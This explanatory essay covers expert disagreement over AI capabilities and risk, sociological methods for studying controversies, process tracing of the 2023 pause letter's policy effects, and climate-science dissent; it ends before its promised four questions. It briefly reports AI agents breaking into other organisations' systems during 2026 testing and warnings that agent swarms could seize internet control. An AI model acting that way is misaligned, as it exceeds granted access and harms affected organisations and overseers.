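# How public expert disagreement about AI capabilities shapes safety policy and research priorities

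## The dispute over AI capabilities and who takes part in it

Experts in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree in public about what AI systems can do and whether future systems will be dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on neural networks that underlies today's systems. Hinton and Bengio are now deeply concerned about the risks, while LeCun is not worried "at all" that AI will wipe out humanity, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Legislators, research funders and AI companies have to make decisions while such prominent experts disagree, and anyone seeking an eminent expert's support for a course of action can usually find it.

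Most of the argument is about large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to hold conversations, write software and work through long tasks as "agents" with access to a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model's capability is what it can do when someone uses or tests it well. This differs from what the model tends to do when nobody is steering it, and from the harm that results. For example, a model may be able to break into a company's servers but never do so. News stories about AI often confuse capability, behavior and harm.

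### Three questions that debate runs together

What AI can do now, what it will do and when, and how dangerous that would be are separate questions. Someone may think present systems are overrated and still fear them, or find them astonishing and expect them to do mostly good.

Present capabilities are the easiest of these to check, and they have changed a great deal since 2023. Two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, were solved with AI in 2026. The second was the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic proved in November with the company's model Claude. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes both results in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* and adds that AI systems found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software that year.

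METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. Its researchers work out how long skilled people need for each of a large set of tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the best model at the start of 2026 had a horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks. That model's successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about twelve hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Williams gives the doubling time as roughly seven months since 2019 and three to four months since 2024. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by a little over three in a year, compared with eight for doubling every four months.

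The claims that language models merely parrot their training text, or that progress is about to hit a wall, are doubts from around 2021 to 2023 that events have answered. The doubts that remain in December 2026 are narrower, and one concerns measurement. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the gains are also becoming harder to measure. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite, some of which require judgment that no program can check automatically. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

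Experts also disagree about how well test results predict performance in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates derived from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated length of tasks a model can finish was 33 times what OpenAI's data showed and 41 times what Google's showed. Both sets of numbers could be right about what they measure, because benchmark tasks have clear goals and checkable answers, while most work inside a company does not.

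What AI will do next depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes better AI systems, which in turn do further research. Some people expect this within a few years, and expect it to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. They usually also expect the world to change very quickly after that, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade. Williams treats these as separate claims, each of which could fail even if the one before it held.

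METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence so far on self-improvement. According to Williams's summary, METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks nearly twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders cannot check the measurement that matters most to the forecast. METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

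Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks people read too much into such figures. A company can automate every task it can specify and still need people for the work between those tasks, which is hard to write down. He cites software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many firms. Those firms ship software somewhat faster but still need engineers.

Past forecasts offer the doubters little support, at least on capabilities. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025. Cotra, who takes rapid progress seriously and now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought that guess was much too conservative. These underestimates concern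 AI's performance on tests, and are weaker evidence about how quickly hospitals or factories will change.

People also disagree about how dangerous rapid AI progress would be. Rinehart (2024) wrote in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* that he had about a dozen conversations with people in AI safety circles, and most of them seemed to assume that reaching superintelligence faster meant a higher risk of doom. He was not convinced. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) asked in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* whether the safety debate should centre on runaway self-improvement.

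Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, wrote in September 2026 that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. Such estimates are judgments, because there are no past cases to calculate them from. Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that at a New York City Council hearing in October, former insiders warned about losing control of AI, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was.

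### Four positions

People in the dispute hold roughly four positions. Grouping them by what they believe is more useful than using the names they give each other, such as "doomer", which are often partly insults.

Capability sceptics hold that current or near-future AI is much less capable than people commonly claim. The best known is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he grants that language models are "often spectacularly correct" but objects that they are also bafflingly wrong at unpredictable moments. The mathematical proofs of 2026 do not refute this, because they show what a model can do at its best and his objection is about reliability. Two months later, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he conceded that the industry's high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected, but repeated that the models are unreliable.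 He wants a pause on building, or at least deploying, AI that people cannot trust, and a deal with China.

Boosters believe that AI is or will soon be very capable, and they expect it to do mostly good. The investor Reid Hoffman said in 2023 that the answer was "not to slow down technology but to accelerate it" (quoted in Schneier and Sanders 2023, *AI Risks*). That year the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy", as Arnold and Toner (2024) noted in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*. Boosters want few new rules and warn that regulation would stifle innovation and let China take the lead. Rinehart argues more carefully that delay also causes harm, and that if advanced AI reduces mortality, society should be willing to bear even large existential risks to get it.

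Warners agree with boosters about how powerful the technology is, but fear it could cause a catastrophe. They include Hinton, Bengio and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In September 2026 Amodei warned that, without more work on safeguards, swarming AI agents could become capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months, according to ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Warners want development to slow until methods of control catch up, but they disagree over whether companies should arrange this among themselves or governments should impose it.

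Present-harm critics argue that harms already occurring should take priority over a possible future catastrophe. Schneier and Sanders, who side with them, list biased policing and hiring systems and the badly paid, traumatic work of contractors in Kenya who helped build OpenAI's products. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company dismissed her, wants courts and regulators to hold AI companies liable under existing laws. Goodman (2026) reported in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that she calls the companies' own proposals "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by firms to shape the rules that bind them. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

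### Where the positions cross

LeCun is only partly a sceptic. He thinks large language models are a dead end, and he left Meta to build "world models", systems meant to learn how physical surroundings behave, at a startup called AMI, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. His argument compares the amount of data a model and a child take in, as Ifeng (2026) explained in a Chinese-language report titled, in translation, *Training AI on Text Alone Will Never Reach Human-Level Intelligence*. A typical model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (word-sized pieces of text), or close to 100 terabytes at about three bytes each. A child has been awake for some 16,000 hours by the age of four, and the optic nerve carries roughly two megabytes a second, which also comes to about 100 terabytes.

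The arithmetic is correct as far as it goes, but bytes are a crude unit for comparing sight with text. What a person sees at one moment mostly repeats the moment before, whereas people have already condensed what they write down. LeCun doubts that learning from text will bring machines to human-level intelligence, but he expects them to reach it another way and has founded a company to pursue that approach.

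He is also unworried, unlike Marcus, the other famous sceptic. Marcus says that his "p(doom)", or estimated probability that AI destroys humanity, is low, but that his "p(dystopia)" is high. He fears pathogens designed with AI's help, wars set off by disinformation, and hacks of critical infrastructure, all of which weak AI could cause if it had too much power over the world. His *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026) lists present damage that critics focused on current harms also emphasise, including deepfake pornography, phishing and surveillance. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) similarly argues that one of the biggest risks is that people believe in superhuman AI and give brittle systems unwarranted authority.

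Some of the people who warn about AI run companies that develop it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", which Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) disputes. In September he wrote that development should be slower than it could be. Critics disagree about whether such executives are sincere. LeCun calls Amodei "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei means what he says, while Gebru's charge of a ploy implies that the companies are calculating. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both Anthropic and OpenAI, insists that the fear is real and that executives tone it down for the press.

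The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems during testing, further blurred the division between the camps. LeCun blames badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which companies test agents, and concludes that the danger is preventable and the alarm misplaced. In a Japanese opinion piece whose title translates as *Don't Be Fooled by AI Companies' Hype*, Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender (2026) also blame the sandboxes, but they conclude that talk of "rogue" models lets companies shift the blame onto their products. They also describe AI's mathematical results as less novel than they looked, a judgment that is badly out of date since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

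Others who share Gebru's distrust of the companies reached the opposite conclusion. The digital rights group Fight for the Future said in its *Statement* (2026) that nobody can really trust these executives but that everyone should believe them about the danger, and it demanded strict regulation of both existing and future harm. Futrelle (2026) made much the same argument in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*.

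Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor are even harder to place. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but were still "normal" technologies. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but people and organisations to change more slowly. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan wrote that this framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He thinks a fully closed loop of AI building AI is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

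Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, classify views of AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles in its way, such as clinical trials that last for years however fast AI finds drugs. They point out that many AI chief executives score high on the first and low on the second, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who work mainly to slow capabilities down. The three researchers favor stronger institutions and a society that can absorb shocks.

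People on different sides of the dispute can want the same law for different reasons. Arnold and Toner argued in 2024 that people who warn about future AI risks and critics focused on present harms could both support independent audits, public tracking of AI incidents and clear liability for developers. They also argued that the feud between the two groups was leaving industry lobbyists with less opposition.

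### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter on pausing AI on 22 March 2023, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk on 30 May 2023. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay on 15 April 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins in July 2026, and Meta followed in early August. Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's warning on 9 September 2026. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Altman did the same that weekend.

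## How scholars study controversies and trace their effects

An expert warning may have had no effect on a law passed a few months later. Political scientists use a method called process tracing to check whether one event caused another, and sociologists of science have studied since the 1970s how experts come to disagree and how their disputes end. Neither group developed its ideas with today's AI in mind, and some of those ideas fit it poorly.

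### How scientists argue and how they stop

Sociologists of scientific knowledge start from a rule called symmetry, which David Bloor set out in 1976. It requires an analyst to explain both sides of a dispute by the same kinds of cause, whichever side proves right. Someone who traces Dario Amodei's forecasts to his company's need for investors must also ask what Yann LeCun's startup gains from his view that large language models are a dead end. An analyst can follow the rule and still think privately that one side has the better evidence.

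Harry Collins studied how physicists argued over gravitational waves, ripples in space that Joseph Weber announced in 1969 he had detected with large aluminium cylinders. Other laboratories built detectors and found nothing. Physicists could not tell whether a detector worked without knowing whether strong waves were reaching the Earth, and they could not know that without a working detector. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. AI testers face it when a model fails and nobody agrees whether to blame the model or the test. Collins concluded that experiments alone could not have ended the argument, and that physicists ended it by persuading and pressuring one another. The physicist Allan Franklin replied that they had ordinary good reasons to reject Weber's result, including an error in his computer program.

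Few people can judge a disputed scientific result first-hand. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) use the term "core set" for the scientists whose own experiments or theories bear directly on the dispute, often a dozen people or half a dozen groups. These scientists stay doubtful for a long time because they keep hearing each other's counter-arguments. Other scientists get a condensed version from journals and colleagues and become certain sooner. People who must act have no use for small doubts, since a government either imposes a carbon tax or does not. Sociologists call this tendency for certainty to grow with distance from the research "distance lends enchantment".

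The core set in the dispute over whether AI is speeding up AI research consists mostly of employees of a few companies, plus the METR staff to whom Anthropic gave access. Physicists who doubted Weber could build their own detectors, but no university can rebuild a company's unreleased models. Rival companies that could repeat the work have commercial reasons not to disclose what they find.

Donald MacKenzie, who had studied the makers of nuclear missile guidance systems, argued in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that confidence in a technology does not simply rise with closeness to it. Those who produce the knowledge know its weak points and have some doubts. Those who use the technology, or belong to the programme without producing the knowledge, doubt least. Those most alienated from the institutions behind it, or committed to a rival technology, doubt most. The trough is the dip where users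 sit on a graph of uncertainty.

Lahsen (2005), in *Seductive Simulations?*, gives a reason to be cautious about reading the trough as advice to trust the makers. She observed and interviewed climate modellers and found that they were sometimes worse than users of their models at spotting the models' shortcomings. She also found it hard to distinguish producers from users. The same may be true of AI. Naam's comparison of METR's estimates with the companies' own data suggests that people who use models for ordinary work see limits that test designers miss.

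Scientists also argue over who belongs in the core set. Thomas Gieryn named this boundary-work in 1983. He showed that scientists draw the line between science and non-science in different places depending on whether they want to take over another authority's domain, expel a rival or keep outsiders from controlling their research. Calling an opponent a "doomer", or dismissing a linguist because she has never trained a model, is boundary-work aimed at expelling a rival.

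Disputes can end without anyone winning the argument. *Scientific Controversies*, edited by Tristram Engelhardt and Arthur Caplan in 1987, distinguishes closure by sound argument, consensus, negotiation, official procedure and loss of interest. Different parts of the AI dispute will probably close in different ways. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled, by evidence, whether AI can do important new mathematics. A vote can end the fight over a bill while the forecasts behind it stay as uncertain as before.

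### Four ways to study the same dispute

Martin and Richards (1995) compared four approaches to studying controversies by applying each to two long disputes, one over adding fluoride to drinking water and the other over treating cancer with large doses of vitamin C.

Positivists accept what the dominant scientists say and ask why anyone still disagrees. After two trials at the Mayo Clinic found that vitamin C did not work against cancer, for example, a positivist would ask why the chemist Linus Pauling went on promoting it. In AI, a positivist would study people who still deny abilities that models have plainly shown. The approach does not work for disputes about superintelligence, because there is no accepted result against which to judge who is wrong. It also depends on the dominant view not changing. In 2022, a positivist would have asked why a few forecasters expected an AI to win gold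 at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, and those forecasters were right.

Analysts of group politics study organisations and the money, supporters, political access and scientific authority they can mobilise. In the fluoridation dispute, they would describe the US Public Health Service and the American Dental Association on one side and local citizens' groups on the other. For AI, they would count lobbyists and donations and note which scientists get invited to hearings. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly argues that rival interpretations of AI matter politically once they produce coalitions, policy demands and collective action. This approach treats scientific claims only as weapons in the dispute, so it can explain who won without determining whether a claim about capabilities was true.

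Sociologists of scientific knowledge go into the laboratory and apply symmetry to the findings themselves. In the vitamin C case, they would point out that the Mayo doctors designed the trials around their own ideas of how a cancer drug should work, which Pauling's side did not share. In AI, they would watch the people who build a benchmark decide what counts as a solved task. They would also ask why LeCun saw the break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026 as evidence of badly built sandboxes, while others saw them as evidence of real danger.

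Analysts of social structure focus on class, the state, the professions or male power rather than on the people arguing. They argue that fluoride suited the leaders of American dentistry partly because it left the sugar industry alone. On AI, they would ask who owns the computing power and what armed forces want from the technology. They would also look for controversies that never start. Martin and Richards, for example, note how little controversy there was over car safety, which one scholar attributed to the car industry's power. Lennard's complaint that talk of doomsday diverts attention from data centres and AI weapons is close to this approach. However, the approach uses broad categories that can miss differences between similar companies. Meta and Anthropic are both large American companies that depend on private capital, yet while LeCun worked at Meta he publicly rejected the fears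 that Anthropic's founders held.

Martin and Richards think analysts do better when they combine approaches. The group politics approach is the natural place to start when tracing effects on policy, but analysts still have to explain why a particular test or signature persuaded people.

### Whether symmetry is any use to a government

A minister who must decide this month whether to license frontier models wants to know whom to believe, and an analyst who explains the reasons for each side's beliefs with equal care does not answer that question.

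Treating both sides symmetrically does not affect them equally either. In *Captives of Controversy*, Scott, Richards and Martin (1990) questioned the assumption that social researchers stand outside the disputes they study. Martin and Richards describe one way researchers get drawn in, which is by finding social causes behind both sides' beliefs. This does more damage to the side with more scientific authority, because people had assumed it was following only the evidence. The method therefore helps the side with less authority, whether or not that side deserves help.

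Collins, who had done as much as anyone to establish the method, came to think it was not enough. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, he said his group had meant to show that science is a craft embedded in society, but that a larger movement with an antiscience flavour swamped the early work. In 2002 he and Robert Evans turned to the question of who counts as an expert. They accepted that scientists have no guaranteed access to the truth and that politicians have to decide before scientists agree. Politicians therefore can't wait for the outcome to show who the real experts were. Collins and Evans proposed treating expertise as something real that people acquire through experience and that an analyst can recognise while the dispute is still running.

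Some scholars who study controversies distinguish between contributory, interactional and referred expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, while those with interactional expertise can discuss that work intelligently with the people who do it. Referred expertise comes from doing comparable work in another field. For example, the manager of a large physics project may be unable to build its instruments but know from experience in another field what building them involves.

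Collins and Evans take their main example from Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl reactor contaminated the hills. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they had long kept sheep near the Sellafield nuclear plant, and they knew more than the government's scientists about how sheep graze and how rainwater runs off the fells. The scientists were reluctant to listen. Collins and Evans count the farmers as contributory experts. They do not count the general public, or scientists speaking outside their own specialism, whom they treat as ordinary citizens.

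Their scheme narrows the authority of AI's most famous disputants. Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun have undisputed contributory expertise in neural networks. But on whether AI agents could seize control of computer networks, or how fast hospitals will change, their expertise is at best referred, and a network engineer or a hospital manager may know more. Former employees of AI companies are in some ways like the Cumbrian farmers, who had learned from years of dealing with Sellafield when to distrust its statements.

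Collins and Evans also separate technical questions from political ones. In their view, people with relevant experience should judge how likely an accident is, but everyone should have a say in how much risk to accept. This lets them say that the tobacco industry falsified evidence, where a strict relativist could say only that the industry had a different point of view. The distinction matters for recognising manufactured doubt, which is doubt that someone creates or pays for to delay a decision.

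Collins and Evans admit that they have little to say about which fields are relevant, which is a large gap in their scheme because much of the quarrel over AI is about that question. Machine learning, computer security, economics and philosophy all have some claim on the question of whether people could control a superintelligence, and nobody has contributory expertise in a kind of system that does not yet exist. Sheila Jasanoff objected in her reply, *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), that citizens do more than add missing knowledge, because they also question how experts have framed the problem. Present-harm critics do this when they ask why extinction should be the subject at all.

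### Showing that a dispute changed a decision

Expert disagreement can affect decisions in several ways, each of which leaves different evidence. It can change how officials frame AI, so that those who had thought of it as a matter of privacy or jobs begin to group it with pandemics, and experts' wording appears in speeches and bills. Politicians who want a law can use a famous scientist's authority to support it, which scholars can trace through who gets quoted, invited or appointed. Officials can also use disagreement as an excuse for delay, saying they will act once the experts agree. Or disagreement can create demand for evidence, when officials who don't know whom to believe pay for tests, reports or a new institute.

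Causes other than expert disagreement can produce the same policy decisions. If lobbying money explains a bill, its text should change where the biggest spenders wanted it changed. If party politics explains it, the policy should reverse when another party takes power. If rivalry with China explains it, one would expect officials to defend it as a way of staying ahead and to leave out whatever would slow their own companies. An impressive new AI product can also alarm scientists and legislators in the same month, so an open letter and a law may appear close together without either causing the other.

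Process tracing helps researchers choose between competing explanations of a single case. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that one explanation predicts and another does not. The paper sorts tests by whether passing them is necessary and whether it is sufficient to confirm an explanation.

| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it does not | Example: did a warning change a law? |
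|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slight support | Slight doubt | The law came soon after the warning |
| Hoop | The explanation survives | The explanation is out | The drafters knew of the warning before they wrote the law |
| Smoking gun | Strong confirmation | Some doubt | A drafter's memo credits a clause to the warning |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmation, and rivals are out | The explanation is out | Records show that drafters had refused the clause, and that only the warning changed their minds |

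Collier teaches the method with a Sherlock Holmes story, "Silver Blaze", in which someone drugs a stable boy by hiding opium in his curried mutton. The police suspect a stranger named Simpson. He fails a hoop test because whoever used the opium needed a dish strong enough to hide the taste, and Simpson had no say in what the household ate that night.

Political scientists have since expressed the tests in terms of probability, using Bayes's theorem. The odds on an explanation after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how probable the evidence is if the explanation is true and divided by how probable it is if the explanation is false. Hoop evidence might have a 95% chance of existing if the explanation is true and 60% if it is false. If the explanation starts at 50%, finding this evidence raises its probability only to about 61%, while failing to find it lowers it to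 11%. Smoking-gun evidence might have a 20% chance of existing if the explanation is true and 1% if it is false. From the same starting point, finding it raises the probability to 95%, while failing to find it lowers it only to 45%. Few officials write down why they changed their minds, so a missing memo is weak evidence that a warning had no effect.

Bennett (2014) points out in *Process Tracing with Bayes* that even smoking-gun evidence for one cause does not rule out others. Collier notes in a 2019 addendum that rival explanations need not exclude each other. For example, a warning and a rivalry can both push a government toward the same policy.

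### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The March 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It also called for independently audited safety rules, new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in May said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it asked for no specific action. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

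Many people who signed the letter did not expect a pause. Several told the interviewers for *Why They're Worried* (2023) that they wanted attention from regulators, politicians and the public. The roboticist Alan Winfield said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts critics' objection that some signatories ran AI companies and could have paused on their own. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the May statement "openly regulatory interference". Nearly all the critics said the two texts neglected harms already happening.

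The claim that the letter produced a pause fails a hoop test because at least one leading developer would have had to stop, and none announced that it had. Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini, and Musk announced his own AI company in July. The closest evidence of a pause was Sam Altman's remark in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not give the letter as the reason and criticised it for lacking technical detail. No government imposed a moratorium.

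The letter's effect on public opinion is harder to judge. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and reports that about 60% supported a six-month pause. Without a matching poll from before the letter, these figures cannot show that it changed public opinion.

The evidence for an effect on framing is much better. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address in September 2023, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in a speech on 26 October. These quotations are very strong evidence that the statement gave leaders words and authority to draw on, but they do not show that it gave Sunak the idea of existential risk from AI. He had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic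 on 24 May, six days before the statement appeared, and the official account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats.

Britain announced on 7 June that it would host the first global summit on AI safety, eight days after the extinction statement. The timing is weak evidence that the statement influenced the decision. There is stronger evidence that the people warning about AI had influence as a group: Sunak's government chose Ian Hogarth to lead its new AI taskforce two months after he published an essay calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". But the government had first presented the taskforce largely as a way to build up Britain's own AI capabilities, and Britain had its own reasons to host a summit because it was looking for influence after Brexit. The warnings probably helped shape the summit's focus, but it is unclear whether the summit would have happened without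 them.

Sunak's October speech also combined a demand for evidence with a delay in regulation. He asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand, said he would not rush to regulate, and announced an institute to test models. At the summit in November, governments commissioned a report on the state of the science, chaired by Bengio, who had signed both texts. A government that thought the experts agreed would have had much less need for the institute or the report. Whether waiting for evidence was an excuse or good sense depends partly on what Britain did with the results.

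The evidence that the warnings influenced policy is weaker in the United States. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The requirement applied above a threshold of computing power, which resembles the letter's proposal to track large pools of it, and the order listed evading human control among the dangers. These similarities are straws in the wind, since policy researchers had discussed such thresholds before the letter. Much of the order also continued the work on discrimination, privacy and jobs in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The claim of influence passes the hoop test, because the order's drafters certainly knew about the warnings, but no public document shows that they wrote any clause because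 of them.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* interprets the open letters, followed by Biden's executive order and the British and American safety institutes, as a sign that fear of losing control drives state policy. It also acknowledges that rising concern does not always change policy, and the sequence alone supports only this more modest claim. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, as the party explanation predicts, but this is evidence about how long the order lasted and reveals little about why Biden signed it.

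## When dissent helps and when it harms: the case of climate science

Expert disagreement led the British government to pay for tests of AI models in 2023, but governments can also cite disagreement for years as a reason to do nothing. Philosophers of science have tried to distinguish dissent that adds to knowledge from dissent that damages it. They take many of their examples from climate science, where researchers settled the central question in the 1990s while politicians and newspapers kept treating it as open.

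### Why dissent usually helps

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people who silence an opinion may be silencing the truth, since nobody is infallible. A mostly wrong opinion may still contain some truth that the accepted view lacks. When nobody challenges a true belief, the people who hold it forget the reasons for it, so even a mistaken critic helps them.

The philosopher Helen Longino made a similar argument about research. Data support a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, and scientists who all share an assumption are unlikely to notice it. Furman's review of *The Fight against Doubt* gives the example of biologists who described the human egg as a passive target for burrowing sperm and neglected its chemical activity. Critics with different assumptions can expose such errors. Longino therefore treated objectivity as a property of scientific communities.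 A community is objective to the degree that it has recognised places for criticism, changes its beliefs in response to it, shares some public standards, and gives qualified members a hearing whatever their rank.

These requirements also limit dissent, because a critic who keeps repeating the same objection and ignores every answer is not responding to criticism either. But Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, asks who should judge whether dissenters have failed to respond, and when a community may stop engaging with them.

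### When dissent does damage

*Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) examines the attacks on the "hockey stick", a graph of past temperatures that Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published in 1998 and later extended back to the year 1000. The line stays fairly level for centuries and then climbs steeply in the twentieth. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, argued in 2003 that the data were bad and in 2005 that the graph's shape came from a statistical choice. According to Biddle and Leuschner, the 2003 paper used an incorrect version of the data and the 2005 paper threw out a pattern that represented the warming itself.

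Joe Barton, who chaired the energy committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the climate scientist Michael Mann in 2005 demanding his funding sources, his computer code and a history of his research. Barton had no authority to compel an answer, but Mann felt he had to give one and sought legal advice. Biddle and Leuschner argue that such dissent slows science because scientists lose time answering objections they have already answered, and colleagues who see this avoid some topics or soften their conclusions.

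The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, offered scientists $10,000 for work contradicting the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Biddle and Leuschner nonetheless reject bad motives as a test for harmful dissent, because scientists often hope for a particular result, and the desire for money or fame can usefully spread them across more lines of research. Motives are also hard to prove.

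Biddle and Leuschner start instead from inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. If regulators wrongly accept the hypothesis that a chemical is harmful, its makers lose money, which is a producer risk. If they wrongly reject it, people fall ill, which is a public risk. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, found an association with harm, but no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen, which bisphenol A resembles. That choice shifted risk from producers to the public, and it also broke a standard of toxicology.

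On this account, dissent from a hypothesis H damages knowledge if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting H is likely to have severe non-epistemic consequences, meaning consequences other than those for knowledge.
2. The research behind the objection violates established conventional standards.
3. That research shows intolerance for producer risks at the expense of public risks.
4. The people who bear the one kind of risk are mostly not the people who bear the other.

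Dissent that meets all four conditions is harmful, but dissent that fails to meet one of them may be harmful too. Biddle and Leuschner add that this holds for societies as they are now, where well-funded networks can give poor research political weight. An attack on Einstein's theory of simultaneity that used bad methods would do little damage, because no powerful industry would gain from spreading it.

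### The trouble with tests, and four questions

In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue that no such test can work reliably, because every proposed way of identifying bad dissent misses clear cases or excludes useful criticism. A ban on financial interests would exclude Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry. Biddle and Leuschner's third condition does not cover people who deny that HIV causes AIDS or that childhood vaccines are safe, because their dissent threatens the profits of drug companies.

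They object to the second condition because the two sides often disagree about whether anyone broke a standard, since one group may see a signal where another sees noise. The hockey stick is an example. In 2006 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that Mann's method did tend to bias the shape of the curve, although this had little effect on the result. McIntyre and McKitrick had therefore made a valid statistical point while politicians were using their work to harass scientists.

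Miller replies that missed cases do not refute conditions that claim only to be sufficient, but he agrees that they make the account less useful. He proposes that dissent is inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, distributes the risks of error unfairly, or uses thresholds of evidence outside a workable range. An industry researcher, for example, fed ladybirds genetically modified corn and found that nearly all had died after eight days. In a second experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and judged the corn safe. Miller's conditions cover more cases, but they are hard to apply when the two sides disagree about the risks themselves. AIDS deniers believed that the treatment caused the symptoms, so they thought it was unfair to treat patients. Miller answers that we should adopt the view more likely to rest on knowledge, which again raises the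 question of whom to believe.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann also reject the policy of discouraging bad dissent, which they called "misguided and dangerous" in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014). They think a society can tolerate a lot of bad dissent if people trust scientists. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, turned to AIDS deniers because he suspected mainstream scientists of racism, and about 330,000 people died unnecessarily.

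Four plain questions avoid some of these difficulties because they ask what a dispute did, and not whether a particular dissenter deserves a hearing.

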